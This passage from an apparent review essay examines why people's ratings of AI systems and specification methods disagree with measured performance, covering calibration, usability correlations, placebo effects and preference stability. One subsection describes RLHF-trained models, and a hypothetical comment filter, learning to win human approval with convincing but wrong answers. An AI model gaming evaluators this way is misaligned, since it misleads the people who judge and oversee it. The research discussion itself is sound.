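Here r is the reward just received, and γ, set to 0.95, makes later rewards count slightly less. The robot then changes the stored value by one-tenth of δ. Suppose all values start at zero and the only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. The first time the robot gets there, the value of its last move rises from 0 to 0.1, and no other value changes. If it takes the same route again, the value of the move before that rises by 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0095. From a starting point ten moves away, the robot's first move would gain value only on the tenth trip, so an observer watching it leave the start would see no improvement until then.

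The earlier finding that people judged progress well does not contradict this. In that study, actual progress meant the total reward the robots earned, so someone who judged only by visible success would have counted as accurate.

*Grounding Insight* gives examples of the mistake but does not count the people who made it, so it is unclear how common the mistake is. Some of the remarks may also have been fair, since an untrained robot chooses many of its moves roughly at random. Hilpert and colleagues propose showing people the average size of δ over the last few moves, ignoring its sign, so that they can see when the robot is learning. They evaluated this signal in simulation, so it is not yet known whether it would help human teachers. It could also mislead them, since unpredictable rewards would keep δ large even after the robot had learned all it could.

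### Predicting the robot's route

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) recorded both ratings and test results as people learned how two robots behaved. One robot delivered a package and avoided mud, unless the detour was too long. The other could save energy by picking up a skateboard. The researcher disguised these features as coloured shapes, so participants had to infer what each was worth from the robots' routes. During the lessons, one group predicted the robot's route in new layouts. Another also explained its predictions. A third saw an incorrect route, explained what was wrong with it and then gave the correct one.

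Afterwards, all 39 participants predicted routes in a final test, and 30 took another test a day or so later. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many routes they got right or in regret, which measured how much worse their routes were than the robot's. Their ratings of whether each example or exercise had improved their understanding were also similar (p = 0.252). The ratings and test results agree only in showing no clear difference, and with 12 to 14 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences larger than about one standard deviation.

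The thesis suggests that explaining one's reasoning and correcting mistakes help people remember how a robot behaves. On average, both groups that did so gave more correct answers in the later test than in the first, while the group that only made predictions gave fewer. But these changes did not differ significantly between groups either (p = 0.590), and only 8 to 12 people per group returned.

The rating in this study had a different problem. People rated whether a particular exercise had improved their understanding, while the test measured how much they understood at the end. Someone who already knew the rule could truthfully say that the last exercise had taught them nothing. In pilot sessions, Narayan noticed that people often found exercises that confirmed what they already believed more informative, so a rating like this could penalize exercises that corrected people's mistakes.

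The written explanations offer some evidence that people who can state a robot's rule also predict its behaviour better. Of the 25 people who gave reasons, 15 mostly wrote about the costs and rewards of different features, such as whether a detour was worth the energy. These 15 generally predicted routes better than those who copied earlier examples or restated the goal. The evidence is weak because some of the other groups had only one or two members.

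### A prediction test can miss what matters

Testing people's predictions of a system is better than asking whether they understand it, but may not show how well they will use it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared how people predicted a system's outputs with how they used it to make decisions. A simulated AI judged whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given percentage, and was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four pictures of similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognized.

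In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation and made their own decision about each meal. Everyone saw both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| AI's decisions predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Own decisions correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decisions correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
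| Preferred by people predicting | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people deciding | 37% | 63% |

The prediction test showed no difference between the explanations. But when people made their own decisions, pictures of similar meals helped them reject the AI's wrong recommendations significantly more often. Their ratings of how well they understood the recommendations did not show this advantage (p = 0.51), and most preferred the list of ingredients.

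Buçinca and colleagues suggest that effort explains the contrast. People who have to predict an AI's decision must study its explanation, while people making their own decision can skip the explanation and accept the AI's recommendation. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. However, only the people making predictions saw the true fat content, so the two tasks differed in more than effort.

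Researchers studying a comment filter should test the kind of understanding its creator will need. If she will have to find wrongly removed comments in a long list, they should give her such a list and count how many she finds. A high score for predicting the filter's decisions one at a time would not show that she would notice the errors without being asked to look.

Testing people can also change their opinions. When the same researchers asked 11 people to think aloud while deciding about meals, eight preferred the pictures, as most people in the prediction experiment had. Talking through each decision may have made them study the explanations more closely. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Chromik and colleagues (2021) in which people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test on the system. Researchers should therefore collect ratings before any test, and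 can repeat them afterwards to see how much the ratings change.

### Measuring the gap

Calibration is how closely people's belief in their understanding matches what they can show. To measure it, researchers can put both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtract:

gap = rated understanding − tested understanding

The gap is rated understanding minus tested understanding, so a positive gap means someone is overconfident and a negative gap means they are underconfident. On a seven-point scale, rated understanding is (rating − 1)/6. Tested understanding can be the share of correct predictions.

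Suppose a creator builds one filter from labels and another from a prompt, rates her understanding of each, and predicts 20 of each filter's decisions. Researchers have balanced the comments as described earlier, so by guessing she would get about ten right for each filter.

| | Labels | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rating (1–7) | 4 | 6 |
| Rated understanding | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Correct predictions | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
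| Tested understanding | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gap | −0.20 | +0.13 |

She predicts both filters equally well but feels that she understands the prompt filter much better. She appears underconfident about the label filter, but that depends on where zero lies. Someone who knew nothing would still score about 0.5 by guessing. Researchers can correct for this with

tested understanding = (share correct − share expected from guessing) / (1 − share expected from guessing),

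which gives (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4 for both filters. The gaps become +0.10 and +0.43, so she now appears overconfident about both. The difference between the filters is 0.33 either way, but only because her test scores were equal. If they had differed, the correction would have doubled that difference.

The subtraction also works only if the two scales measure the same thing in the same units. A rating of 7 would have to mean that she expects to predict every decision, and each step on the scale would have to represent an equal amount of understanding. Few people use rating scales so precisely. A more direct method is to ask her how many of the 20 decisions she expects to predict correctly, then subtract the number she gets right. Her estimate is still a belief, but it is in the same units as her score.

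Scores on short tests depend partly on luck. Someone who would correctly predict 70% of decisions in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90% on 20 questions. The lowest scorers will include some people who were unlucky, and they will look more overconfident than they are. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that this effect, called regression to the mean, accounts for part of the well-known finding that unskilled people overestimate themselves, though researchers dispute how much. Good and bad luck tend to cancel out in the average gap across all participants. To compare weak and strong performers, researchers can use half the questions to sort people into groups and the other half to calculate their gaps.

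The average gap can be zero even if nobody is well calibrated, because half the participants could be overconfident and half underconfident by the same amount. A method can also reduce the gap by lowering people's confidence rather than by teaching them more. For example, having creators explain how a zipper works might make them less confident in their filters, but they would know no more about the filters than before.

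## Why do ratings and performance come apart?

A creator can misjudge how much control she has over her filter, how accurate it is and what it has learned. Her rating then depends partly on other things, such as how hard the filter was to build. But some of the disagreement between ratings and performance comes from how researchers measure and compare them. Researchers need to know how much of the disagreement this explains before they look for causes in people's judgement.

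### How closely the two usually agree

Studies found weak agreement between ratings and performance long before present AI systems. For *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (2007), Hornbæk and Law requested the raw data behind 386 papers and obtained usable data from 73 studies. In the 39 studies that measured both effectiveness, such as freedom from errors, and satisfaction, the average correlation was 0.164. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, the more satisfied of two randomly chosen people would also have performed better about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if satisfaction and performance were unrelated. The link is weak but fairly consistent, since 86% of the studies found a positive correlation.

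Sauro and Lewis, in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009), found much closer agreement in data from 90 usability tests, many of them run by software companies. Ratings people gave right after a task correlated at 0.51 with whether they had completed it. By the same calculation, the more satisfied of two people would have done better about 67% of the time. When people rated the product only once, at the end of the test, the correlation was 0.24.

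The obvious explanation is timing. Someone who has just finished a task remembers it clearly, while someone who rates a product after ten tasks has to combine them all and may also think of the brand or of past experience with the product. But 0.51 is an average over seven ways of pairing ratings with results, and the choice of pairing makes a large difference:

| Ratings compared with task completion | Correlation |
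|---|---|
| After each task, with every attempt counted separately | 0.42 |
| After each task, averaged for each person | 0.42 |
| After each task, averaged for each task | 0.68 |
| Once after the whole test, for each person | 0.24 |

Comparing the two rows that have one score per person helps isolate the effect of timing. The correlation falls from 0.42 to 0.24 between them, but they come from partly different tests. Among 325 people who gave both kinds of rating, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.35. Timing therefore seems to matter, but less than the difference between the headline figures would imply.

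The tasks also differed. Sauro and Lewis mostly had data on tasks with a clear end, such as creating an expense report. Nearly all their data sets recorded whether people finished, compared with only about a fifth of the studies that Hornbæk and Law analysed. A person can usually tell whether an expense report has gone through, but not how a comment filter would score on comments she hasn't seen. Experiments on specification methods probably have more in common with Hornbæk and Law's varied studies, which produced the lower figure.

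*Usability Evaluation of TV Interfaces*, in which people did ten tasks on a television, fits the same pattern. It reports significant correlations between every subjective and objective measure except scores from a satisfaction questionnaire of the kind people usually complete at the end of a test.

More recent data suggest that outsiders cannot easily tell what a user thought of a conversation from a record of it. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined about 5,000 rated conversations with AI assistants that guide people through recipes and do-it-yourself jobs. Three annotators read transcripts and rated each conversation from the user's point of view. Their ratings correlated at 0.70 with each other, but only at 0.24 with the users' own ratings. None of 39 features of the conversations and users correlated strongly with users'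 ratings either.

### How much is measurement error?

Random error in either measure makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than chance, and its effect on a correlation is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the performance score).

Suppose the true correlation between satisfaction and performance is 0.5, and the reliability is 0.6 for the ratings and 0.5 for the performance scores. The observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.27. Random measurement error alone would reduce the correlation by nearly half.

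Measurement error is unlikely to explain all of the weak agreement in usability studies. Hornbæk and Law found an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.81 for standard satisfaction questionnaires and 0.74 for researchers' own. With ratings this reliable, a true correlation of 0.5 would shrink to 0.164 only if the performance scores had a reliability of about 0.15. Some short tests are that unreliable, but 0.15 seems too low for a typical study. Sauro and Lewis also doubt that unreliable questionnaires explain why end-of-test ratings agree less with performance, because the questionnaires in their data had an average alpha of 0.85.

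However, alpha can make ratings look more reliable than they are, because a bad mood that lowers all of someone's answers in one sitting counts as a real difference between people. Researchers would have to ask the same people again on another day to find out how stable their opinions are.

Performance scores are often the weaker measure in experiments on specification methods. In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, the measured difference between the two agents' match rates had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points across people, while the true difference had a standard deviation of perhaps 5. The reliability of the measured difference is therefore 5²/15², or about 0.11. Even if participants had reported exactly how much better one agent was for them, their answers would have correlated with the measured difference at only √0.11, or about 0.33. With ten times as many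 questions, this limit would rise to about 0.75.

Comparisons between methods suffer more from random error than scores for one method do. If ratings of two filters are equally reliable and vary equally between people, then

reliability of the difference = (reliability of each rating − c)/(1 − c),

where c is the correlation between the two ratings. Someone who gives generous ratings will rate both filters highly, so c is often substantial. With a reliability of 0.8 and c at 0.6, the difference has a reliability of only 0.5. The two ratings share a person's generosity, which cancels out when researchers subtract one from the other, but the random errors remain.

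Some errors affect answers to several questions in the same way instead of varying randomly. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) found a correlation of 0.60 between people's ratings of an AI agent and their ratings of the outcome of their work with it. A good agent may produce good outcomes, but a pleasant impression of the agent can also raise the rating of the outcome. The researchers therefore scored the quality of the work with a separate rubric, so that later comparisons between quality and experience would not partly compare people's opinions with themselves. Adding more satisfaction questions would not solve this problem, because the same impression would influence all the answers.

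However, Longo (2018), in *Experienced mental workload, perception of usability, their interaction and impact*, asked people to find information on three popular websites and concluded that ratings of usability and workload measure different things. The two ratings predicted performance much better together than separately. A study that finds no link between performance and one rating may therefore have used the wrong rating.

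### Why averages can agree when people do not

Suppose several groups of people each use a different filter. A person's rating depends on the quality of the filter and on how generously they rate things. Their measured performance depends on the same quality and on luck. If v is the variance in quality between filters and u is the variance that generosity adds to ratings and luck adds to performance, the correlation between the averages for groups of n people is

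r = v/(v + u/n).

With v at 1 and u at 4, the correlation for individuals (n = 1) is 0.20. For averages over 20 people it is 0.83, because much of the generosity and luck cancels out, not because anyone's judgement has improved. A company could use average ratings to choose among many products, even though it could learn very little from one customer's rating about how well that customer had done.

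For real products, usability ratings and task success seem to agree somewhat, both for individuals and for the average scores of systems. Kortum and Peres compared the two measures in a field study and in a laboratory study that controlled how successful people could be, and they report reasonably strong positive correlations at both levels.

A correlation between averages can also mislead, depending on how researchers form the groups. In *Predicting Task Completion with the System Usability Scale*, Sauro reports that the correlation between people's usability ratings and their success within a test was usually between 0.2 and 0.3. When he grouped 833 users by the percentage of tasks they had completed, rather than by the product they had used, the correlation between the groups' average ratings and their completion rates was 0.9. People who completed nothing did rate products lower, on average,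 than people who completed everything, but that doesn't establish that people succeed more often with the product that has the better average rating.

Experiments on specification methods usually compare only two to four methods. With two methods, the correlation between average ratings and average performance can only be 1 or −1 (unless there is a tie), so it can't show how closely the two agree. Researchers can instead check whether both measures favour the same method. Hornbæk and Law describe an earlier review of 57 studies, by Nielsen and Levy, in which the two measures favoured the same method about three-quarters of the time. Averaging also does not remove an influence that raises everyone's rating of the same method, and several such influences are likely when people specify what an AI system should do.

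### People rarely see the performance

People can't base a rating on results they haven't seen. Sauro, in *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?*, examined 5,594 failed task attempts. In 14% of them, the user gave the highest possible satisfaction rating. Sauro thinks a major reason is that users don't always know they have failed.

His data also show that bad ratings were more informative than good ones. People succeeded in about 71% of all attempts, 83% of those with the top rating, and 22% of those with the bottom rating. This may be because people notice obvious failures and miss hidden ones, although a task can also be easy to fail and pleasant to attempt.

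People's direct estimates of their performance are often poor too. In six of the studies that Hornbæk and Law analysed, people's judgements of how well they had done correlated with their results at an average of 0.22, which was not significantly different from zero. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.80, so success was much easier to judge on some tasks than on others. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. METR later found signs of a speed-up but could not estimate it reliably.

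Experience may help people notice differences in performance. In *The Effect of Computer Experience on Subjective and Objective Software Usability Measures* (Kissel, 1995), 12 people looked up account numbers using typed commands, a menu and a scrolling list. The menu was fastest, but five people rated the list best. Ratings matched performance more closely among people who had used computers for longer or knew more kinds of software, though with 12 participants this is only a hint. Everyone correctly ranked the typed commands last, perhaps because that difference was large enough to notice.

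A comment filter hides some of its mistakes from the creator who rates it. She may read an abusive comment that it wrongly kept and be annoyed, but she never finds out about a friendly one that it wrongly removed. She will then give too much weight to the mistakes that reach her page, and a filter that removes too much may seem better than it is.

Jones and colleagues' experiment on AI assistants supports this explanation, because people learned to follow the helpful assistant rather than the misleading one only if they saw the correct answers. But participants in the comment study saw how their filters had performed and still did not agree on a favourite, so not seeing performance can't be the only reason for the gap. People may also misread what they see because they think they understand the system better than they do.

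### Effort comes first and accuracy pays later

A questionnaire at the end of a session captures all of the effort of specifying a system but almost none of the benefit. At the rates in the comment study, a creator who receives 200 comments a day would read about 14 fewer unwanted comments a day with a prompt filter than with a label filter, but would also miss about as many that she wanted. After 15 minutes in a laboratory, she has done the tiring work of writing a prompt but has not yet experienced either effect.

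Effort can affect ratings even when success hardly varies. Sauro describes 26 people who did the same tasks in two programs for reporting expenses. They completed 89% of the tasks in one and 97% in the other, but gave them usability scores of 53 and 82 out of 100. Nearly everyone could do the tasks with either program, so the ratings reflected how unpleasant the tasks were to do, and completion rates alone would have missed most of that difference.

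Preferring the easier method can be reasonable. Suppose one method takes ten minutes longer but produces a filter that saves a minute a day. The filter makes up the extra time after ten days, so the easier method is better for a creator who needs the filter for a weekend, and the slower one is better for a creator who will use it for a year. If participants in an experiment aren't told how long they will use the result, they have to guess, and two people who want the same thing can then choose different methods.

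### People value what they have made

Effort can also raise a rating. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) found in *The IKEA effect* that people who had assembled a plain storage box offered $0.78 for it on average, while people given the same kind of box ready-made offered $0.48. In further experiments, the effect disappeared when people failed to finish an object or had to take it apart. Effort therefore seems to add value only when people complete the work.

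A creator might become attached to a set of rules in the same way. If she has spent an hour choosing phrases, she may rate the finished filter more highly than an identical one written by the software. This attachment would raise her rating, while tiredness would lower it. The hour of work could make her dislike the process but like the product, and a single question about overall satisfaction would mix the two.

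The evidence from storage boxes may not apply to filters, because people want a filter for its function rather than as a possession. The kitchen experiment by McDonald and Gonzalez is a closer match to filters, but its players may have liked the partner they had configured because they valued control for its own sake. To test for attachment alone, researchers would have to give people a finished system they could no longer change.

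### Expectations of AI

If people expect an AI system to help them, they may believe that it has. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues tested this in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022). Participants unscrambled letters to form words, and the researchers told some of them that an AI would adapt the difficulty to suit them, although no such AI existed.

In the first experiment, which had 255 usable participants, one group was told that the system would respond to their mistakes and another that it would read their stress from a webcam. A third group expected no help. The story about mistakes raised people's expectations of their own performance and their ratings of it afterwards. The webcam story had no significant effect on either. All three groups solved similar shares of the puzzles.

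The second experiment had 75 usable participants, each of whom attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam system and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the system and 21.1 without it. They actually solved 61.2% of the puzzles with it and 60.8% without it, a difference of less than one-fifth of a puzzle. Using the system made people less optimistic, but their ratings fell by about the same amount for both conditions, so after finishing they still rated their performance significantly higher with the imaginary system.

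Checking whether ratings correlate with performance, as is common, would not have detected the problem. In the first experiment, people who rated their own performance higher tended to solve more puzzles, with a correlation of about 0.4 in every group. The ratings were therefore a reasonable guide for comparing people within a group, but they were misleading for comparing the group that heard the story about mistakes with the group that got no help, because the story raised ratings without changing performance.

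Later work suggests that such expectations can be hard to change. According to *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people kept their positive expectations of a sham AI after using it, even when the researchers had described it negatively.

Expectations do not raise every rating, however. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 people click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. In two of three rounds, they believed that AI was improving the cursor's movement, either by predicting it or by reading signals from a sensor on their other hand. These were the averages:

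| | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1–7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Usability (0–100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |
| Speed and accuracy (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |

People expected to do much better with AI, but the stories had no clear effect on workload, usability or performance. The drop in usability for the imaginary biosensor was significant by one test (p = 0.02) but not by a test better suited to the data (p = 0.10). If the drop was real, participants may have disliked resting a hand on a sensor.

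The mouse and puzzle experiments conflict less than they seem to. Kosch and colleagues also found no effect on workload, but people's opinion of how well they had done rose in their experiments. The workload questionnaire in the mouse experiment included a question about performance, which showed no difference, but participants could see at once whether each click had hit its target. In interviews, many still described the supposedly predictive mouse as smoother or faster. Expectations may therefore have most influence when people have to compare results they can't easily observe, as they do when choosing between two newly built filters.

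An expectation effect should favour methods that sound more like AI. But prompts did not rank first in the comment study, so any such advantage was too small to outweigh people's other reasons for their rankings.

### Systems that learn to please

Training a system on people's approval can also make its ratings diverge from its performance. Many chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model receives a higher reward for answers that people prefer, or that a second model predicts they would prefer. This works well if people approve of answers because they are correct. But when people can't check an answer, the model can also get their approval by making a wrong answer more convincing.

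Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and people approve of 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is 60%. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that people approve of 60% of them, the overall rate rises to 70%, but still only half of the answers are correct.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained language models on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then asked people to judge the answers in a limited time. Training made the answers more convincing but not more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Other researchers later reported serious bugs in the training code and did not find the effect after correcting one of the experiments. It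 is therefore uncertain how often ordinary training has this effect, although the incentive exists wherever people reward answers they can't check.

The risk differs between specification methods. A filter that writes a reason for each decision and learns from the creator's approval might learn to write reasons she finds agreeable, however well or badly it filters the comments. If she instead labels comments before she sees what the filter would do with them, its reasons can't influence her labels. For the same reason, she should judge the test comments before she reads the filter's reasons.

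### Telling the causes apart

Each cause leads to a different prediction about what would widen or close the gap. Researchers can test them by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | What researchers change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden performance | Half the participants see how each filter handled comments they had labelled earlier | Only people who see the results shift towards the more accurate filter |
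| Effort now, benefit later | Participants learn that they will use the filter for a week or for a year | People who expect to use it for a year choose the more accurate filter more often, even if both groups have seen the same results |
| Attachment | People rate the same filter, presented as their own or as someone else's | The filter gets a higher rating when people think it is their own |
| Expectations of AI | Researchers describe the same filter as AI or as a simple word list | The AI description raises ratings |
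| Training on approval | People rate the system before and after such training, without knowing which is which | Ratings rise without accuracy, mainly in cases that people can't check |

The tests of attachment and expectations are the easiest to interpret because the filter never changes, so any difference in ratings must come from the person's beliefs about it. The other tests require filters that differ in accuracy, and researchers would have to measure that difference on enough test comments to be sure of it.

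Showing people the results is the most useful single change, but it does not identify a cause by itself, because it might also weaken people's faith in an AI label or reveal that a persuasive system is often wrong. Suppose ratings of two filters disagree with accuracy until people see the results, and then agree. The earlier ratings could have disagreed because people couldn't see how well the filters performed, or because people held a mistaken expectation that the results corrected. To test these explanations, researchers could vary both the display and the description, so that half of the people in each display group hear the AI description and half hear the plain one. If the description makes no difference even among people who have seen no results, expectations did not cause the gap.

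The effort explanation is distinctive in predicting that information about accuracy will not be enough to close the gap. A creator could know that the prompt filter is more accurate and still choose labels because they take less effort. Asking her separately about the process and the finished filter would show whether she disliked the work or the result. Researchers could also build both filters from labels and prompts she had already provided, then let her choose between them. If she then preferred the more accurate one, the effort of specifying it had affected her earlier choice.

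Some disagreements may remain after all these changes. A creator may have seen the results, expect to use the filter for a year, know nothing about who or what built it, and still prefer the filter with the lower score. She may have changed her mind since she labelled the test comments, or she may care about mistakes that the score counts as minor. In either case, the problem may be with the score rather than her rating.

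## Can the objective score be the one that is wrong?

An objective score can mislead because the record of what a person wants is wrong, or because the formula counts differences that don't matter to her.

### Objectives that belong to someone else

Researchers who assign an objective have to assume that participants have adopted it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave seven people five reward functions in a simple navigation game and collected demonstrations and comparisons for each. They acknowledge assuming that they could "incept" a reward function into a person's head, which may be difficult in other settings.

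Suppose researchers tell a participant that a mug's height and its distance from a laptop matter equally, but she thinks distance matters more. Her demonstrations will keep the mug well away from the laptop, and a robot that learns from them perfectly will get a lower objective score. The researchers would then count her disagreement with them as a failure of the method.

Turning instructions into numbers can add to the error. In their scoring, Tung and colleagues weighted asphalt as exactly two and a half times as bad as grass, a ratio participants could not have known from their instructions.

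Stating the goal in words may also favour prompts, because someone writing a prompt can copy the instructions, while someone giving demonstrations has to translate them into movements. Outside the laboratory, people writing prompts first have to work out what they want.

### Labels that go out of date

A person's own labels avoid these problems, but her criteria may shift while she works. Participants in the comment study labelled their test comments before they built any filters. Suppose a creator marks every sarcastic comment for removal, then reads more sarcasm while writing her prompt and decides that she likes it. If 10 of her 100 test comments are sarcastic, a filter that follows her new wishes perfectly will score only 90%, compared with 100% for one that follows her old wishes. A method could therefore score lower because it helps people think about what they want.

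Researchers can check for this by asking her to relabel some test comments at the end, without showing her what any filter did with them. If most of the changes go the same way, such as from "Remove" to "Keep" for sarcastic comments, her criteria have probably shifted. Changes that go both ways about equally often, with no clear pattern, look more like random inconsistency.

### Choices that change from day to day

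People don't always make the same choice twice, even when nothing relevant has changed. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to be included, over up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the positions of the patients and their details varied to make the pairs harder to recognize.

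For each pair of patients, the researchers measured stability as the share of times a person chose the one they picked more often. Average stability was at least 99% for three easy pairs and between 86% and 88% for three controversial ones. Only five people made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. They were less stable when the two patients came out nearly equal on the features they cared about. A common model of choice in reward learning makes the same prediction:

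P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R_A − R_B)))

R_A and R_B are the rewards of the two options, and β measures how consistently the person picks the better one. When β is 1.73, the person picks the better option about 85% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, but only 59% of the time if they differ by 0.2.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session's answers. Models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. Some of the disagreement arose because each session had only about 60 questions. Even models fitted to a simulated person who always followed the same rule agreed on only 89% of pairs.

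### The consistency ceiling

Inconsistent choices limit how often even a perfect system can match them. Suppose a creator compares pairs of comments and in 85% of them picks the one she prefers, with random slips on the rest. A system that always predicts her real preference will match 85% of her choices.

If she answers the same questions at two sittings, her answers agree when she picks her preferred comment both times or slips both times. The chance of this is

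0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745.

Her earlier answers predict her later ones less well than the perfect system does, because both sets of answers contain slips. A researcher who mistook the 74.5% match between her own answers for the highest possible score might conclude that a system with a match rate of 80% represented her views better than she could herself, when it would actually be five points below the perfect system.

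| Picks preferred option | Perfect system's match rate | Agreement between two sittings |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90.5% |
| 85% | 85% | 74.5% |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 52.0% |

Researchers can observe only the last column, but they can work backwards from it. If a is the share of repeated questions that she answers the same way,

ceiling = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

An agreement of 74.5% gives a ceiling of 85%. Forty repeated questions are too few to estimate one person's ceiling well, because chance alone could put the estimate between about 74% and 94%. If 50 similar people each answer 40 repeated questions, the range narrows to roughly 84% to 86%, or somewhat wider if people differ in consistency.

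The formula works only if her two answers to a question are independent. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, the estimated ceiling will be too high. If her preferences change between sittings, the estimate will be too low, because researchers will mistake a real change for noise.

The formula also assumes that she is equally consistent on every question. Suppose she always picks her preferred comment on half of the questions and does so 70% of the time on the rest. The true ceiling is still 85%, but her answers agree on 79% of questions, so the formula gives 88%. Uneven difficulty always makes the estimate too high. Researchers can reduce the error by estimating ceilings for easy and hard questions separately, or by asking some questions more than twice.

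When a test concentrates on cases where two systems disagree, many of those cases may be close calls for the person too, so the highest achievable score may be lower than on a random sample of cases.

Repeated questions can't reveal a mistake she makes every time. If she always picks the longer of two comments without meaning to, her answers will agree perfectly and the ceiling will appear to be 100%. Her choices could also form a stable circle, in which she prefers comment A to B, B to C and C to A. Comparisons can produce such circles, according to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models as judges. A system that gives each comment a single score can match at most two of the three choices, however consistently she makes them.

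### Defending an answer they had rejected

Asking people to explain their choices may not reveal mistakes either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, participants were shown their selected answer alone on a new page and asked to justify it. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labelled it their selection.

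Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, as they wrote their justifications. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Earlier experiments found a similar rate when researchers swapped photographs of faces that people had chosen between.

The other 91% did not all defend the wrong answer, however. Language models sorted the justifications by which answer they described, and Wu reports checking the classifications manually:

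| Justification | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9% |
| Described the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the rejected answer on the page | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice, perhaps because they remembered it and barely read the new page. The clearest evidence that people argued for an answer they had rejected is the 21% whose reasons fitted only that answer. Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed it but said nothing at the time.

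The swaps happened after participants had chosen, so they don't show that the original choices were wrong or that people would choose differently another day. Wu leaves repeated choices to future work. But the experiment shows that a plausible written reason is weak evidence that a choice was recorded correctly. If software stored the wrong answer, asking people to justify or confirm it might not expose the fault.

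People may also notice more swaps when the choice matters to them. The participants were judging unfamiliar text on someone else's behalf, and their choices matched the data set's existing labels only 56% of the time. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. A creator with firm views about abuse on her own page might notice more swaps than someone comparing two answers about Venus.

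### What people say and what they choose

A person's description of her preferences can conflict with her choices, and a researcher who treats either as ground truth may mark the other as wrong. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary work emails and asked which email in each pair they would rather have AI help with. The 16 emails differed in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. After 15 comparisons, each person ranked these four features by importance.

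Urgency had the best average rank, at 2.06, followed by effort at 2.18. But across the 16 emails, urgency had almost no correlation with how strongly people preferred help, while effort had a correlation of about 0.60. The researchers then tested how well three sets of weights predicted the 750 choices:

| Source of weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type of request | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
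| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| People's rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| People's choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

Lai and colleagues conclude that people misjudge what drives their preferences. They suggest that urgent emails come to mind easily, and that people would rather say they need help with deadlines than admit to avoiding effort.

The evidence is weaker than the researchers' phrase "complete preference inversion" implies. People ranked urgency and effort almost equally, but the weights based on those rankings differ by 10 points. The researchers also tested the choice-based weights on the same 750 comparisons they had used to derive them, which gave those weights an advantage. That advantage can't explain the whole difference, since a model tested on comparisons it was not trained on still got 60.5% right.

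A more basic difficulty is that urgency could matter to everyone and still have no average effect on their choices. Some people might want help with urgent emails to save time, while others might refuse it because they would have no time to check the draft. Both groups could truthfully rank urgency first, and their choices would cancel out. The researchers did compare each person's ranking with that person's choices, but 15 comparisons give only a rough estimate of one person's four weights.

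Even if people misjudge their own choices, that doesn't mean a system should always imitate those choices. A creator may click on every insult and still mean it when she says she doesn't want to read insults. A match rate based on her clicks would penalize a filter that did what she asked.

### The right route from the wrong weights

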